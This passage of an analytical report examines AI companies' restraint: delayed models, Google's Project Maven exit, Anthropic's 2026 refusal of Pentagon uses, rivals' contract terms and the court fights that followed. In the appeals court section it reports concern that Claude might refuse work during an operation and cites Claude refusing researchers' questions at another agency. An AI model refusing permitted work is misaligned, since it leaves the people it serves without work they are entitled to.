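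OpenAI published its statement on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches noted that they set no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement. A company could make that commitment without changing its plans for the following year. GPT-6.2 came out three weeks after the prospectus, so OpenAI was almost certainly preparing it already and didn't release it to exploit Anthropic's delay. But the release does show that the delay gave OpenAI no reason to wait.

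Anthropic's actions didn't always match its words either. Ten days after Amodei called for a slower frontier, it released Opus 5.5, which Mowshowitz soon considered clearly the best model available. In October *Politico* revealed a draft law that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under it, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. In November Amodei wanted regulators to be able to block models that reach dangerous capabilities without matching safeguards. A rival trying to judge how much regulation Anthropic would accept could have drawn opposite conclusions from the draft law and Amodei's November position.

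On the evening of the September essay, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that otherwise their appeals were a bid to shape regulation in their own favour. Anthropic has since partly met that challenge by postponing a training run, while OpenAI has slowed down only where its own accidents forced it to.

Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, explained the gap as a prisoner's dilemma in which neither company wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. He thought the stock market also discouraged companies from slowing down, and AI shares did fall after the September essay. But Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day in November when Amodei announced the delay. Some funds had to buy the shares because an index provider was adding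 the company to its lists at that day's close, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay. It does suggest that they didn't expect six weeks to cost Anthropic much.

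## Companies that refused a customer or a use

When a company postpones a model, outsiders can only estimate what its rivals would otherwise have done. A refused contract leaves clearer evidence, because the customer usually hires another supplier, which outsiders can identify. Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026 each turned down work for the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Others then did the work, much as the older chemist told George would happen.

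### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to automatically identify people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the software. About 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the work in 2018, according to NeuronFeed, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told staff it wouldn't renew the contract, which ran until March 2019. A week later it published principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons.

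The Pentagon had nine months' notice and already had other suppliers, including the start-up Clarifai. By December 2019, the press was reporting that Palantir, a data-analysis company, had taken over Google's part. Any gap therefore lasted nine months at most and may have been much shorter. Google was one of the best companies at image recognition, so the programme may have lost some quality, but that's hard to judge from outside. Maven grew into the Maven Smart System, which combines images with other intelligence to help commanders choose targets. In 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for it.

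The refusal had a longer effect on Google itself, which kept its weapons pledge until February 2025. That July it signed one of four Pentagon contracts, each worth up to $200 million, to build AI prototypes for uses that included "warfighting". OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the others, according to Biddle (2026), *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. In April 2026 Google also agreed to supply its models for classified work. Hours before news of the deal came out, more than 560 employees had protested, about a seventh as many as in 2018 (The Next Web, *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*).

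Google's staff won a policy in 2018 that bound the company for almost seven years, but the Pentagon still got its system, probably at most a few months late. Google had written the policy itself and could delete it without anyone else's approval.

### What Anthropic refused

By 2026 the military was using Claude in Maven and many other systems. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began, mostly from facts that neither side contests. Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but its terms had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but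 kept those two bans.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that he had many other vendors who had never raised them. Companies usually justify carrying on by saying that someone else will build the technology if they don't, but here the customer used that argument as a threat. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage national security systems, or might invoke a law forcing it to supply Claude without the limits.

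In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. He thought today's models were too unreliable for such weapons, though he accepted that the weapons might one day be vital to national defence. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind, because the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so Anthropic expected to lose the work to a rival and wasn't trying to deprive the military of AI.

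The limits were also weaker than the publicity suggested. They existed only in the contract, and the court found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Amodei said that, as far as he knew, they had never got in the military's way. Anthropic was refusing permission for future uses, and there is no public evidence that the Pentagon had wanted to use Claude in either way before.

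### The terms other companies accepted

President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products on 27 February, and OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company won't allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions about people. The first two closely match the limits Anthropic had insisted on, and OpenAI thought its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's.

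But OpenAI also accepted "all lawful purposes". Its clause on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so it doesn't forbid a weapon that the Pentagon may lawfully let act alone. Anthropic's ban had no such exception. OpenAI says its contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies even if they change later, but the clause on human control, as published, gives no date for the policies it relies on.

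OpenAI has more practical control than Anthropic had. By its own account, its models run only in the cloud, behind filters it operates, and its engineers with security clearance help oversee them. It argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on board. That argument is reasonable for a drone that has lost its signal, but a weapon with a good connection could in principle take its instructions from the cloud.

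OpenAI's terms on surveillance changed within days. On 26 February Amodei complained about the government buying Americans' data. The contract wording OpenAI published two days later didn't mention bought data. On 2 March OpenAI announced an extra clause against deliberately tracking Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". It also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. OpenAI presented the addition as a clarification, but the timing suggests the public row helped produce it. If so, it's the clearest improvement in contract terms to result from Anthropic's refusal.

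Google seems to have accepted weaker terms than OpenAI. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), citing The Information, reported that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI kept "full discretion" over its own. The agreement reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions, though The Jerusalem Post noted that Reuters couldn't verify this. A Google spokesman said the company still believed that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

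| | Mass surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Technical control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's terms, which the Pentagon rejected | Banned | Lethal autonomous warfare banned | None after delivery |
| OpenAI's terms, by its own account | Deliberate surveillance banned, including with bought data | Banned where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI runs its own filters |
| Google's terms, as reported | A stated principle, with no veto | A stated principle, with no veto | Google adjusts settings on request |

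Outsiders can't fully check any of this. The Intercept (2026) quoted Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, who thought OpenAI might know that its red lines were fake, or might understand the contract differently from the Pentagon. Six months later, a freedom of information lawsuit produced a version of OpenAI's contract in which the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that OpenAI called the document an early draft and said the company had rejected that wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

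By 1 May the Pentagon had also signed up Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, SpaceX and others for classified work. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said one company's agreement required respect for civil liberties and human oversight of missions in which AI acts on its own. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that guardrails were negotiable with all the companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). The Pentagon would evidently accept limits on these subjects, but not a supplier that could forbid a lawful use.

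The companies that replaced Anthropic were worse on the two points it had raised, because most of their limits match the law and Anthropic's went further. The difference may be small in practice for OpenAI, because it can monitor its models and Anthropic couldn't monitor its own. It is larger for Google, if the reports are right.

### Seven months to switch

OpenAI signed within hours, but the Pentagon took much longer to stop using Claude. On 6 March its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which gave them until 2 September (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). On 10 September Michael said the move was about 90% complete and that he expected to finish it that month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The work in Maven had moved months earlier.

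Seven months is long compared with the gaps between American companies' models, and it shows how slowly a large organisation can change suppliers even when its leaders are in a hurry. The Pentagon required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, even as it banned contractors from using the model. The refusal therefore created extra work for the Pentagon but never left it without a frontier model.

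Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found xAI's Grok "way faster". He had a strong incentive to say so and gave no test results. An unnamed official told Vincent that they could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's chatbot portal, GenAI.mil, which couldn't run agents or connect to an inbox, so the complaint is little evidence of which company's model is better.

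The dispute also made the next refusal easier to handle. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on one model a mistake it needed to correct regardless of its dispute with Anthropic, and it now has several suppliers on its classified networks. If OpenAI objected to some use next year, the Pentagon could switch to a model it already runs, perhaps in days. Anthropic was hard to replace in February partly because nobody had prepared to replace it, and its refusal removed that advantage for every other supplier as well.

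### The penalty and the courts

Google lost only a contract in 2018, but Anthropic also had to fight the government. The California court ruled on 27 August that the order to federal agencies and the ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic were illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. The judge held that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked but couldn't punish Anthropic this way.

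On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain by two votes to one. It applied a different law, which in the majority's view doesn't require a supplier to have bad intentions. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that Claude might refuse to work during an operation. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at another agency. The California court had found that this agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not the version built for national security work.

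On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Unless the court reverses the ruling, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, and contractors who use it in their work for the Pentagon risk breaching their contracts. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three such rulings since 2018.

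The penalty could discourage other companies from setting limits. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials told the court that no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes might lead to the same label. But Anthropic survived its refusal well. Harris and Cho reported in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that contractors had become cautious but public use of Claude had surged, and by August the government was discussing how to work with the company on Mythos. A smaller company with no famous product might not have found other customers so easily.

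The dispute put autonomous weapons and bulk data purchases in the news for months, but it hasn't produced a law on either. At the end of April, Axios reported that Congress was stalled on military AI. Without a law, the limits depend on contracts that the public mostly can't read and that the Pentagon can renegotiate with whichever supplier is most willing.

### Facial recognition for the police

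IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stepped back from selling facial recognition to American police within four days in June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition altogether. Amazon paused police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell to police departments until there was a national law.

Specialist suppliers, meanwhile, went on selling to the police. They included Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photographs from websites and social media, and longer-established companies such as NEC and Idemia. The three large companies had little police business to give up. Microsoft said it wasn't selling the technology to American police departments at the time, and Amazon's best-known police customer was a county sheriff's office in Oregon. The pauses therefore probably made very little difference to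 what the police could buy.

Amazon hoped that Congress would use the year to write rules. Congress passed none, and in 2021 Amazon extended its pause indefinitely. Unlike Google's weapons pledge, the pause depended on a law rather than on what competitors did, so Clearview's sales gave Amazon no reason to end it. Several cities restricted police use of the technology, but some did so before the companies acted. San Francisco banned its police from using it in May 2019.
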